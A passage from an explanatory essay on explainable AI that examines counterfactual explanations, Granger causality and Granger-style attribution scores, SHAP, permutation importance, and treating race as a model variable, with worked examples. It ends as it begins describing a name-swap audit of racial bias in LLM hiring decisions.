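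White and Garcez object that Wachter and colleagues took this form of statement from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge without arguing that it also works as a theory of explanation. The comparison with a person's beliefs is also limited. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that one kind of reason explanation assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable beliefs and concerns, which opaque models lack. It concludes that explainable AI is better understood as providing causal explanations. If so, the accompanying causal claim is more important to the method than the comparison with beliefs.

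A more practical defence is that an explanation can be useful without being complete. Wachter and colleagues suggest basing an explanation's content on what it is meant to help a person do. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) distinguishes types of explanation with different standards, such as those that expose a model's inner mechanisms and those that make its output understandable. White and Garcez themselves accept that a data scientist may want the full equation, while a bank customer may only want to know which features mattered most.

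Buijsman likewise values methods that don't meet the definition of an explanation. For example, a method that highlights the important parts of an image might show that a classifier relies on human fingers to identify a tench, a kind of fish. Engineers could then see that something has gone wrong, without needing a general rule, and realise that the training photographs nearly always show someone holding the fish.

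The practical defence is strongest when someone wants to contest a decision. If changing only the race field turns Alex's refusal into an approval, he has grounds for a complaint even if he doesn't know how the model weighs salary against savings.

It is weaker when the aim is understanding, which Wachter and colleagues also list as a goal. Baron says that genuine understanding requires true beliefs about causes and the ability to draw accurate conclusions about similar cases. One changed case can give the applicant a true belief about a cause, but the applicant must still guess about nearly every other application in the table.

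One changed case may be enough for someone who wants to act on the explanation, if their plans match it exactly. An applicant who can save another $5,000 while keeping the same salary doesn't need the rule. But if they plan to give up a weekend job that pays $5,000 a year, they will need $31,000 in savings, which they can't work out from the changed case alone.

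## What Granger-style scores show about a model and about the world

A counterfactual explanation concerns only the model's output. A Granger-style score also involves the target, which here is repayment. A high score for savings might therefore mean that the lender's model relies on the savings field, that savings figures carry information about repayment, or that having savings helps people repay. Part of this ambiguity is older than machine learning, and Granger wrote about it from the start.

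### Granger's cautions

In a 1969 paper, Granger defined causality and then narrowed the definition to one that researchers could test. In the rest of the paper, "causality" means "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". D is the set of series the researcher chose to include, "linear" restricts the predictors to linear ones, and "in mean" refers to judging predictions by the variance of their errors. Granger notes that judging them differently could change the conclusion about whether one series causes another.

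Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, argued that a sound test must rely mainly on how well the models forecast data not used to fit them. Using such a test, they could not reject the hypothesis that advertising does not cause consumer spending, but found some evidence that spending may cause advertising.

Granger also had doubts about the name. According to Wikipedia's article on Granger causality, he used the phrase "temporally related" in 1977 and later stressed that some studies outside economics had used the test to reach "ridiculous" conclusions.

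Amblard and Michel describe the Granger test as measuring statistical dependence between the past of one process and the present of another. The test uses only records of what both processes did, whereas an experimenter can freeze one and see what happens to the other. The test can also find that two series Granger-cause each other. Sometimes this reflects real feedback, but Maziarz (2015), in *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy*, warns that a hidden common cause can produce the same result.

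### A perfect prediction without any influence

Suppose a company's head office sets a new price every day. The price takes one day to reach shop X and two days to reach shop Y. If Z(t) is the price that head office sets on day t, then

X(t) = Z(t − 1)
Y(t) = Z(t − 2)

and therefore Y(t) = X(t − 1). Let each day's price be independent of the last, with a variance of 1. Shop Y's past prices are then useless for predicting its next one, and the error variance is 1. With yesterday's price at shop X, the error variance is 0. No series could do better, so X passes Granger's test as convincingly as anything can.

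But X has no influence on Y. If the manager of shop X puts the wrong price on the shelf today, shop Y will still charge what head office decided. In the notation for interventions, P(Y(t) | X(t − 1) = 5) puts all the probability on a price of 5, while P(Y(t) | do(X(t − 1) = 5)) is the same as if nobody had touched the price at X.

When the data include head office's decisions, Z, shop X's prices no longer count as a cause of shop Y's, because Z(t − 2) already predicts Y(t) perfectly and adding X cannot improve the prediction. But Z doesn't count as a cause either, because X alone also predicts Y perfectly, so the test finds no cause of shop Y's prices. If shop X sometimes mistypes a price, its records are no longer a perfect copy of head office's decisions. Removing Z then makes the prediction worse, while removing X does not, so the test correctly identifies Z as the cause.

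One of Granger's own examples involves imperfect measurements of an unrecorded cause. Suppose the outdoor temperature affects the next day's electricity demand, and two thermometers each record the temperature with some random error. Either thermometer alone would pass Granger's test, although neither affects demand. With both in the data, each can still count as a cause under the definition, but Granger writes that neither does. If the temperature, each thermometer's error and the unexplained part of demand all have a variance of 1 and are independent from day to day, removing either thermometer raises the variance of the prediction error from about 1.33 to 1.5, so both count as causes. They stop counting only when the data include the temperature itself, as Granger recommends.

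Anderson (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Granger*, argues that measurement errors act like missing variables. Whether a Granger test finds a cause, and how strong that cause appears, can depend on what the data include.

The test can also miss a real cause that never varies in the data. Hendry (2017) mentions a car's brake cable, which can make the brakes fail if cut. In records from cars with sound brakes, the cable is always intact, so leaving it out cannot worsen any prediction of when the cars stop.

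Angelis, Quinzan and colleagues (2023), in *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data*, relate Granger's test to causes in Pearl's sense, meaning series on which an intervention would change the target. Their main conditions are that:

- the target equals some function of its causes plus random noise,
- this noise is independent of everything that came before,
- no effect comes before its cause, and
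- none of the candidate causes affects the target instantly.

If nobody records head office's decisions, the example of the two shops violates the condition on noise, because those decisions are the only "noise" in shop Y's prices and they match shop X's earlier prices exactly. The conditions still allow a hidden factor to affect several candidate causes, as long as it doesn't also affect the target directly.

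### From the target to the output

Schwab and Karlen argue that Granger's assumptions, that information is complete and that causes precede their effects, are safe to make for a model. Their argument is about the model's output, ŷ, and they restate Granger's definition with ŷ as the effect, so that an input causes ŷ if removing the input makes ŷ harder to predict. But the formula for their score compares each output with the true label, y.

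If the effect is the model's output ŷ, the full set of inputs predicts it without error, and removing an input matters only as far as it changes that output. If the effect is the real outcome y, we can't safely assume that the inputs include everything relevant or that none of them is an effect of y. A borrower's health may affect repayment without appearing in any field, and a cough may be an effect of the infection that the model is meant to detect.

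A model that adds two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, outputs 3 when the inputs are 2 and 1. Masking x₁ with a zero lowers the output by 2, to 1, and masking x₂ lowers it by 1, to 2, so x₁ has twice the effect of x₂ here.

Now suppose the target is 2. With both inputs, the squared error is (2 − 3)² = 1. Without x₁ it is (2 − 1)² = 1, so x₁ scores 0. Without x₂ it is (2 − 2)² = 0, so x₂ scores −1. x₁ has the larger effect on the output, but it scores 0 because masking it moves the output from one above the target to one below.

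Changing the target would change the scores but not the model's arithmetic. The last two columns show each score divided by the sum of the scores, as in CXPlain.

| Target | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Share for x₁ | Share for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2.25 | 1 | −0.5 | 200% | −100% |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | −4 | −3 | 57% | 43% |

A little algebra gives the general pattern. Let r = y − ŷ be the amount by which the output falls short of the target, and let δ be the drop in the output when we mask an input. The score is then

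(r + δ)² − r² = δ² + 2rδ

If masking an input leaves the output unchanged, δ is 0 and so is the score, whatever the target. A nonzero score, positive or negative, therefore proves that the output depends on the input. A score of 0 doesn't prove that the output is independent of the input, because the score is also 0 when δ = −2r, as it is for x₁ when the target is 2.

For a good model, averaging Granger-style scores over many new cases removes most of this difficulty. Suppose the model always returns the true average of y among cases with the same inputs. Its errors r then average to zero for any given inputs, so the 2rδ terms cancel and the average score equals the average of δ², which measures how much the input changes the output. But CXPlain explains single cases, in which r is seldom zero.

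### Negative scores and later events

The table also shows a problem with the shares. Schwab and Karlen say the shares lie between 0 and 1, but their paper gives no rule for handling negative scores before the division. When the target is 2, the prediction would have been perfect without x₂, yet dividing −1 by −1 gives x₂ all the credit. When the target is 1, both inputs make the prediction worse, but their shares look like those of two helpful inputs. When the target is 2.25, the shares are not proportions, so an explainer cannot learn them by the paper's method, which treats them as a probability distribution.

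Schwab and Karlen take absolute values when they compare CXPlain with other methods, but this is a separate step to put finished explanations on a common scale. Their software lets the user choose how to mask an input and how to measure error, and its instructions don't mention negative scores. Two simple repairs fail when the target is 2. Taking absolute values still gives x₂ 100% of the credit, and replacing negative scores with zero leaves no credit to divide among the inputs.

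In the earlier loan example, savings scored 0.15 and salary 0.03 for a borrower who repaid. The model gave a repayment probability of 0.9 with both inputs, 0.6 without savings and 0.8 without salary. If the same borrower had defaulted, the errors would have been 0.81, 0.36 and 0.64, and savings would have scored −0.45 and salary −0.17.

The lender's software calculated its output long before anyone knew whether the borrower would repay. Granger's theory assumes that the future cannot cause the past, yet the score depends on whether the borrower later repaid. The two are consistent if the score describes what improved the prediction, as Schwab and Karlen say when discussing the method's limitations, because whether a prediction was good does depend on later events. But elsewhere they describe the score as the degree to which an input contributed causally to the output, and the example shows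 that this is a different quantity.

The software's instructions also suggest fitting the explainer to the data that trained the original model, whereas Ashley and colleagues advise testing on new data. Suppose a lender's model has memorised that one borrower with size 44 shoes repaid. Masking the shoe size will raise the error for that borrower, although shoe size would not help predict anyone else's repayment. The score correctly shows that the model uses shoe size, but a reader could easily conclude that shoe size is related to repayment.

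### Masking an input and retraining without it

Granger's test fits a separate regression without the series, so the coefficients can adjust to the remaining information, whereas CXPlain runs the same model with and without a feature, without refitting it. The two procedures can give opposite results even when every model involved is perfectly accurate.

Suppose a lender's data contain each applicant's salary twice, once from the application form (x₁) and once from the employer (x₂), and the two figures always agree. The target equals the salary, and the trained model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For an applicant whose salary is 3 (in tens of thousands), masking x₁ with zero changes the output from 3 to 0 and raises the squared error from 0 to 9. Masking x₂ changes nothing. But if engineers remove either input and retrain the model, it will be just as accurate using the other, so retraining gives both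 inputs a score of zero.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Retraining shows that neither field contains information that the other lacks, which is useful to a bank deciding whether to stop asking employers for salary figures. Masking shows which field the existing model uses, which an auditor of that model needs to know. In the dispute over race, for instance, a bank might retrain its model without the race field and find no loss of accuracy. That wouldn't show that the original model ignored race when it refused Alex, because the new model may be using postcodes instead.

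Schwab and Karlen replaced the separately trained predictors of the attentive mixture of experts with masking, which made the method usable on any existing model but also changed what the score measures.

Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, asked whether masking in a single network could recover the results of Granger's test. They trained one network to predict several series at once, masked the whole past of one series, and compared the network's test errors with and without masking. They repeated this many times, randomly switching off some of the network's internal units. They measured their confidence that the series was a Granger cause by the share of repetitions in which masking increased the error. In some versions, they also masked random series during training so that the network learned to predict without them, which makes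 masking more like retraining.

They tested the method on simulated sets of three series, with three data sets for each of these structures:

| Structure | Links | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| chain | A affects B, and B affects C | 0.88 |
| fork | A affects both B and C | 1.00 |
| collider | A and B both affect C | 1.00 |

A score of 1 means the method ranked every true link above every false one, and random guessing would score about 0.5. In another simulation, with a linear system, a network could learn the structure even without masking during training, provided the researchers took precautions against overfitting.

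In the three-series simulations, however, the data contained every cause, including the common cause in the fork. Each cause took effect one step later, and the noise was independent. The experiment is good evidence that one network can replace Granger's many regressions in a case where the regressions would have worked. It doesn't test what happens when the common cause is missing from the data, as with the two shops.

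Sultan and Ombao also conclude that a series is not a Granger cause if its score is negative, meaning that masking it lowers the error. They consider such results plausible in networks with far more parameters than they need. Their conclusion is reasonable as a claim about the series, but it would be wrong to conclude that the series has no effect on the network's output, because the error could fall only if masking changed that output.

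### Replacing error with change in output

Some researchers using the Granger-style method measure the change in the model's output without using the target. In *ACGAN-GNNExplainer*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) explain graph neural networks by masking one edge at a time and recording how much the predicted probability changes, which they call Granger causality. They then treat the edges with the largest changes as the "real" explanation and train another network to generate similar explanations for new graphs.

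In *Machines Explaining Linear Programs*, Steinmann, Zečević and colleagues (2022) had to leave out the target. A linear program finds the best solution to a problem within certain limits, so it has no separate true value to predict. They note that methods which need a model error cannot be applied to linear programs directly. Instead, they use methods such as occlusion, which scores an input by the difference between the output with and without it. They also describe CXPlain as a comparison of outputs, although CXPlain's formula compares errors.

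One of their test problems concerns a firm with two products, which sell for 1 and 2 and draw on the same two limited resources:

maximise x₁ + 2x₂, subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10 and 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10

Here x₁ and x₂ are the quantities to make, and neither can be negative. The best plan is to make ten of the second product and none of the first, for revenue of 20. If we remove the second product, the firm can make only five of the first, and revenue falls to 5. Removing the first product changes nothing. The second product therefore scores 15 and the first scores 0. Calculating these scores only requires solving the problem again with each product removed.

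These scores are informative, but they have very little to do with Granger's definition, which compares how well two sets of information predict something. When researchers drop the prediction target, they are left with the ordinary test of changing an input and observing the output, which Baron's argument already covers. Calling the result Granger causality adds no further evidence that it is causal.

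The change in output is often a better measure than the change in error when the question is what caused a particular output. It doesn't depend on later events, and it isn't zero when an input moves the output from one side of the target to an equal distance on the other. It also works for new applicants without a second model like CXPlain's explainer, and needs only one run per input plus one for the original case.

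Measuring error is better suited to finding out what makes a model accurate. A hospital might want to know which of its tests improve a model's diagnoses. A test that changes the diagnoses, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, without improving them overall would be of no use. To find out which tests help, the hospital should average the scores over many new patients and, if it plans to stop doing a test, retrain the model without it.

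### Telling cause from effect

In *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, Behnam and Wang (2024) reject the causal claims of Granger-style explainers such as Gem because Granger causality shows only that one variable helps predict another, not which is the cause and which is the effect.

This criticism is largely right when applied to claims about the world. A symptom helps predict an infection because the infection causes the symptom, but a table with one row per patient doesn't show which caused which. Time series are less vulnerable because Granger's test uses the order of events. But records can be too infrequent to show that order, and in the example of the two shops, X is not a cause even though the order is clear.

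The objection fails for a fixed model because the direction of causation is known. A graph neural network computes its prediction from a molecule's graph, and the prediction cannot add or remove a bond. If deleting an edge changes the output, the deletion caused the change. A bank's decisions may well affect applicants' finances, and so the inputs of later applications, but they cannot affect the inputs of the run that produced them.

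Behnam and Wang propose CXGNN, which builds a structural causal model around each node of a graph, using small neural networks as the equations, and trains these networks to reproduce the node's label. It then selects the node whose causal model best accounts for the label and returns the part of the graph around that node as the explanation. They report that CXGNN is significantly better than other explainers at finding exactly the right part of the graph.

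Whether this is evidence about the model depends on what counts as the right part. In these tests, researchers often make artificial graphs by attaching a small pattern, such as five nodes in the shape of a house, to a larger base, such as a tree. The pattern determines the label, so researchers treat it as the correct explanation. But Behnam and Wang point out that a graph neural network might not learn to recognise the house. If houses usually appear on trees and trees are easier to recognise, the network may rely on the tree instead.

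If a network relies on the tree, an explainer that picks out the tree has correctly found what caused the output, but the test counts this as a mistake. An explainer that picks out the house gets a full score, even though removing the house might not affect the output. The test therefore measures whether an explainer can find what produced the label in the data, which is the same as what the network used only if the network uses the house.

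Before running the test, researchers could check whether the network relies on the house or the base by moving houses onto other bases and seeing which one the predictions follow. Choosing graphs that the network classified correctly is not enough, because a network that relies on the tree base will also be right whenever the house and the tree appear together.

This distinction is especially important for CXGNN because it is trained on the graph's structure and node labels, without running the original network on altered graphs. Behnam and Wang allow the label to be either the true one or the network's prediction. Even when it is the prediction, CXGNN provides less direct evidence of what the network responds to than a method that deletes an edge and checks the new output. CXGNN may be good at finding patterns that determine a label, but its success in this test doesn't show that it explains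 networks better than Gem does.

### Pedestrians and basketball players

A study of models that predict people's movements shows how a Granger-style score can be much more informative about a model than about the world. These models predict where a pedestrian, car or player will go next from their past path and the paths of others nearby. Their designers had claimed that the models work well partly because they account for how people respond to one another.

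Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, tested this claim by removing the neighbours from each scene and measuring the effect on the model's error. Unlike CXPlain's score, their main score uses Shapley values, which average the effect of removing a neighbour over many combinations of the others. They also published the errors with all neighbours present and with all removed. The table gives these errors for Trajectron++, an existing model, and for their modified version, which treats each neighbour separately. Each figure is the average distance between the real path and the closest of the model's predicted paths, and the scales differ between data sets.

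| Data | Trajectron++, with and without neighbours | Modified version, with and without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrians (ETH-UCY) | 0.30 and 0.31 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| a university campus (SDD) | 1.35 and 1.35 | 1.39 and 1.39 |
| city traffic (nuScenes) | 0.49 and 0.49 | 0.26 and 0.26 |
| basketball (SportVU) | 4.86 and 6.62 | 4.78 and 7.49 |

On the first three data sets, which researchers commonly use to compare such models, removing everyone else made almost no difference. Makansi and colleagues also added people from other times or scenes, who could not have influenced the person in question, and found that these people scored about the same as real neighbours. They conclude that the models don't use interactions on these data sets, contrary to the designers' claims. On the basketball data, neighbours mattered a great deal, and real ones scored much higher than random ones.

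Makansi and colleagues say explicitly that a small score doesn't show the absence of a causal influence, because the model may not have learned to use it. Pedestrians may therefore influence each other even when the score is small. If we already know that people step aside for one another, a score near zero is evidence of a failing in the model. Retraining the same kind of model without neighbours wouldn't show whether pedestrians influence each other either, since a model that ignores neighbours will predict equally well without them.

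A positive score is better evidence about the world, but only under certain conditions. According to Makansi and colleagues, Granger's reasoning is valid if effects take time, the data include all common causes, and the predictor uses the past as well as possible. It also requires that the data contain no exact coincidences that hide a real influence, such as shop X copying head office's prices perfectly. They consider these conditions hard to meet exactly. In basketball, a coach's instructions could coordinate two teammates' movements, so that one player's path helps predict the other's even if neither is watching the other.

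The size of the score also depends partly on the model. Removing the neighbours raised the error by 1.76 for Trajectron++ and by 2.71 for the modified version. Both columns cover the same games, so the players' influence on one another cannot explain the difference. The modified version's error rose more because it relied more heavily on the neighbours.

The same figures show that masking can exaggerate how much information an input contains. Without neighbours, the modified version's error was 7.49, while Trajectron++'s was 6.62 with the same information. At least 0.87 of the modified version's rise in error therefore came from its learned dependence on the masked inputs, rather than from a lack of information about where the player would go.

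Makansi and colleagues mention that some researchers consider it wrong to measure the strength of a cause by leaving it out, and recommend replacing it with random values. This is another reason for caution about the size of a Granger-style score. When Makansi and colleagues replaced neighbours with random players from other games, they reached the same conclusions about which inputs mattered.

### What each score supports

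How much we can conclude from a score therefore depends on whether it measures error or output, and on whether the model could adapt to the missing input. In the table, a positive result for output means that the output either rose or fell.

| Measure | What a positive result supports | What a result of zero leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| change in output after masking | this output depends on the input | whether a different replacement value would have changed the output |
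| rise in error after masking | this output depends on the input, and is closer to the target than it would be with the input masked | whether the input changed the output without changing the size of the error |
| rise in error on new data after retraining | the input helps this kind of model to predict the target in a way that the other inputs cannot replace | whether the original model used the input |
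| Granger's test on time series | one series affects the other, if the data include every common cause and show the order of events | whether the predictor missed a real influence, or another series carried the same information |

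## Whether one input can be changed while the others stay fixed

Counterfactual explanations and Granger-style scores both rely on changing one input while the others stay fixed. In real data, inputs rarely vary separately. People with high salaries usually have more savings, and hardly anyone aged 19 is retired. Some critics therefore doubt that changing one input on its own makes sense or tells us much. Whether they are right depends on whether we are changing an entry in a data field, the fact that the entry records, or a category such as race, which may not be a single variable.

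### Entries and the facts behind them

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats an input and the fact it records as separate variables, such as the savings field and the money in the applicant's account. The two normally match, but when a tester intervenes on the savings field, it holds whatever the tester typed, while the account, the salary and the salary field stay as they were.

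A person's salary and savings may be correlated because one affects the other or because both rise with age. The model's input fields for salary and savings are correlated only because they record those facts. Neither field affects the other, so a tester can change one and keep the other fixed, however closely the facts are related.

With two inputs, the average output after an intervention on the first is therefore

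E[ŷ | do(X₁ = x₁)] = E[f(x₁, X₂)]

The right-hand side fixes the first input at x₁ and averages the output over the values that X₂ takes in the whole population. If we merely observe that X₁ equals x₁, we average over only the values of X₂ that occur with x₁.

### Dividing credit between an input and its copy

SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, can give different results depending on whether we set an input or observe it. It uses Shapley values, which began as a way to share out a team's earnings. If the members join one at a time, each adds some amount to the earnings on arrival. That amount can depend on who has already joined, so each member's share is the average of what they add across every possible joining order.

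In an explanation, the inputs are the team, and the amount to share is the difference between this output and the model's average output. An input "joins" when we start using its actual value. Until then, we have to fill in something else, and researchers disagree about what that should be.

Janzing and colleagues give an example with two inputs and the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which doesn't use x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁. Both are 1 in half the cases and 0 in the other half, so the average output is 0.5. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and this difference is to be divided between the two inputs. The lender in the previous section had the same kind of data. It held each salary twice, but its model used only the figure on the application form.

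| How we fill in a missing input | Order of joining | Average output after the first joins | Added by x₁ | Added by x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from cases that match the known input | x₁, then x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| from cases that match the known input | x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| from all cases | x₁, then x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| from all cases | x₂, then x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two methods differ only when x₂ is added first. If we observe that x₂ is 1, we can infer that x₁ is 1, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ gets the credit. If we set x₂ to 1, x₁ is still as likely to be 0 as 1, so the expected output stays at 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, conditioning on observed values gives each input 0.25, while setting the inputs independently gives x₁ 0.5 and x₂ 0.

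A positive Shapley value of the first kind therefore doesn't show that the output depends on the input. Knowing x₂ is enough to predict the output perfectly, but changing x₂ never alters it. For claims about what caused the output, Janzing and colleagues are right to prefer the second method.

The theory behind SHAP required conditioning on observed values. Because this is hard to compute, the software approximated it by treating the inputs as independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was in fact the right calculation, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to correct it.

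They also compared the two methods on linear models and found that independent sampling gave smaller errors. But they measured error against each input's coefficient multiplied by the input's distance from its average, which is exactly what independent sampling aims to compute for a linear model. The experiments show how much the methods' results can differ, but they don't add evidence about which method is right.

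*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between changing inputs independently and conditioning depends on the application. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends independent changes for debugging a model and conditioning for measuring how informative an input is. Suppose a bank's model ignores the race field but uses postcodes that closely track race. Conditioning gives the race field some of the credit for the model's output. A regulator might find that useful because it reflects a real difference in outcomes between groups, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model used the race field.

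### Inputs unlike any in the training data

Setting inputs independently can create combinations that never occur. In the example above, it produces rows where x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. This is not a problem when the function is known to be f = x₁. But when a model has learned from data, the data did not determine what it should return for such rows.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, make this objection to permutation importance, a method that shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error rises. If the data record both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as well as pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, add the example of retired children and extend the objection to SHAP.

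Hooker and Mentch simulated a target that was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, so they knew the correct ranking of the inputs. When the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for neural networks, linear models and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. When two of the inputs were given a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the networks and forests ranked those two above three others with the same weight, and often above an input with a larger weight. The ranking for linear models stayed correct.

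Hooker and Mentch used a simpler simulation to show why. They trained a random forest on 200 cases in which the target depended only on x₁, but x₂ was closely correlated with x₁. Where cases were plentiful, the forest's predictions followed x₁. Hardly any cases had one input high and the other low, and in those regions the predictions varied with both inputs. Shuffling x₂ moves many cases into those regions, which makes x₂ look important.

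This result is correct about the forest. In those regions, changing x₂ changes the output, so x₂ is a cause of the output by Woodward's definition. The result does not show that x₂ affects the forest's predictions much in ordinary cases, or that it helps to determine the target. The objection therefore limits what we can learn from an independent change, but it does not show that the change had no effect. Unusual combinations of inputs can also matter in themselves, because a typing error or a fraudulent application can produce one.

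Borgonovo and colleagues propose predicting each input from the others and shuffling only the part that the prediction misses. They first convert the values to a standard scale, which keeps the results within the range of the data. The altered rows then look much more like real ones. But an input and its perfect copy predict each other exactly, which leaves nothing to shuffle. Both would score zero, although the output depends entirely on x₁.

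The restricted score measures the information that an input has and the others lack, which is close to what retraining without the input measures. It can't replace the unrestricted test for finding out which inputs a model uses. Borgonovo and colleagues themselves cite a proof that, with unrestricted shuffling, the average squared change in the output is zero if and only if the model doesn't depend on the input.

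For many explanations the problem is small. If a lender changes the savings field from $25,000 to $30,000 on an application with a salary of $75,000, the result is still an ordinary application. But changing "employed" to "retired" on a 19-year-old's form produces an application that a lender would rarely see.

### Choosing the replacement value

Janzing and colleagues point out that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only once we specify what the input should have been instead. Methods that mask an input replace it with zero, an average or a sample of other values, and this choice can determine whether the input seems to have helped or harmed the applicant.

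Under the loan rule (salary + 5 × savings), the applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores 200,000. Suppose that applicants' savings are equally likely to be $5,000, $10,000, $25,000 or $40,000, but that those who earn $75,000 have either $25,000 or $40,000, with equal probability.

| Replacement for the savings figure | New score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 75,000 | What do these savings add, compared with having none? |
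| the mean, $20,000 | 175,000 | What do they add, compared with the average amount? |
| the savings of a random applicant | 175,000 on average | How would the score change, on average, if the field held someone else's figure? |
| the savings of a random applicant with the same salary | 237,500 on average | How does this figure compare with those of people who earn the same? |

The applicant's savings figure raised the score by 125,000 points compared with zero savings and by 25,000 compared with average savings, but lowered it by 37,500 compared with the savings of people on the same salary. All three statements are true of the same rule, with the salary field held at $75,000.

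Replacing the applicant's savings with the mean or with a random applicant's savings gives the same average score because the rule is linear, but the decision can differ. The applicant is still refused with average savings, which suggests that the savings figure made no difference. If the savings are drawn at random, the applicant gets the loan one time in four, when the figure drawn is $40,000.

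A replacement value can also be unrealistic on its own. If a form records marriage as 0 or 1, the mean might be 0.6, which no real form contains. In a photograph, replacing pixels with zero usually produces a black patch, and a classifier may respond to the patch as if it were an object. CXPlain masks an input by replacing it with zero or the mean, so the input's share of the credit depends partly on the replacement. Two reports that savings deserve 83% of the credit are comparable only if both use the same replacement.

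### Grouping inputs that depend on one another

Critics may also say that Woodward's definition of a cause, which involves changing one variable at a time, distorts any model whose inputs depend on one another. Baron replies that the tester can group the dependent inputs into one variable and change them together, as with explanations that change several inputs.

Baron also mentions "fat-handed" interventions, which keep the variables separate but change several of them at once. Woodward's definition doesn't clearly allow identifying causes this way, so Baron prefers to group the variables.

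Grouping inputs avoids impossible combinations but doesn't show which input made the difference. Suppose we group x₁ with its copy x₂ and change the pair from (1, 1) to (0, 0). The output of f = x₁ changes from 1 to 0, so the pair is a cause and both inputs count as parts of it, even though f doesn't use x₂. Conditioning similarly gave x₂ credit because it varies with x₁.

Suppose Alex suspects that a bank's model refused him because of his race. If the tester groups race with postcode because the two are correlated, changing both together may reverse the refusal whether the model uses race, postcode or both, so Alex couldn't learn from the reversal whether the model used his race.

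A tester can edit correlated inputs separately, so correlation in the data does not justify grouping them. Grouping is necessary when the software links the fields, for instance by calculating an applicant's age from the date of birth. A tester who changes the date of birth then changes the age as well, and can't avoid this without altering the program. Using Baron's solution only for such cases preserves most of the detail a person needs to contest a decision.

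### Race as a variable

*From What Ifs to Insights* gives the example of a defendant who learns that a risk-assessment tool would have rated them low-risk if they had been over 30 and white. If the tool has a field for race, a tester can check this by changing the age and race entries. But the statement seems to be about the defendant, and it is much less clear what it would mean for the same person to have been of another race.

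*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that causal models misrepresent categories such as sex and race. Its main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into, and it disappeared within departments. Pearl represents this with an arrow from sex to admission and a second path from sex to admission through choice of department. The "direct effect" of sex is the difference that sex would make to admission if the choice of department stayed fixed.

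This calculation assumes modularity, which means that one can change any causal link in the model without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption for sex. In their view, the social pattern that steers men towards mathematics and women away from it is part of what sex means as a social category, rather than a separate effect of a bodily trait.

They compare this with being Catholic. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of what the religion is, not causes or effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays, we would have changed what "Catholic" means rather than isolated the influence of Catholicism from that of Mass.

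They also argue from what makes discrimination wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and unkind, but earlobes have no wider social meaning. Rejecting people because of their sex is wrong in a distinctive way because sex affects how people are treated throughout society. A model that removes those patterns of treatment to find the effect of "sex on its own" also removes what made the question important.

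Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race could make sense of a statement such as "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have got the loan." Sceptics about race deny that there is any such property to change. Social constructivists hold that history and relations of power create racial categories, so one can't change a person's race while keeping the rest of their life fixed. The statement fits most easily with the view that race is a biological attribute, but Kasirzadeh and Smart regard that view as scientifically outdated.

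They add that people can disagree about which imagined situation is most similar to the real one. A Nora who was not Latina might have grown up on the same street or a different one, and the answer to the loan question could depend on which we imagine. They want designers to state what they take race to be and why they hold some facts fixed.

One reply is that an audit changes a signal of race, not race itself. The computer scientist Matt Kusner and colleagues make a version of this reply, saying that experiments can intervene on the perception of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject it because people have no single, agreed perception of race either.

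Their answer works against any claim to have changed perceived race, since a tester rarely knows what a decision-maker perceived. It is much weaker against a claim to have changed only a particular entry or name. Replacing one name with another is a definite change, and the tester can observe whether the output changes too. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a similar experiment is easy to imagine, in which someone tells a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and then observes the decision. But they deny that the result isolates the effect of Catholicism.

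So the experiment is coherent, and the disagreement is about how to describe its result. The critics are right that describing it requires social knowledge. Researchers must know how people associate names with race to choose names that signal race, and a difference in results between two names counts as racial discrimination only because of those associations.

### An audit that changes only names

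In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 large language models by varying the names on candidate profiles. They wrote four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only the first and last names differed, with one profile given a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, both from lists used in earlier experiments with human employers.

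The researchers gave each model one profile at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a telephone interview. They used the setting that makes a model give its most probable answer, which removes most chance variation. They subtracted the percentage of "yes" answers for Black names from the percentage for White names. The table gives the results for four of the models.

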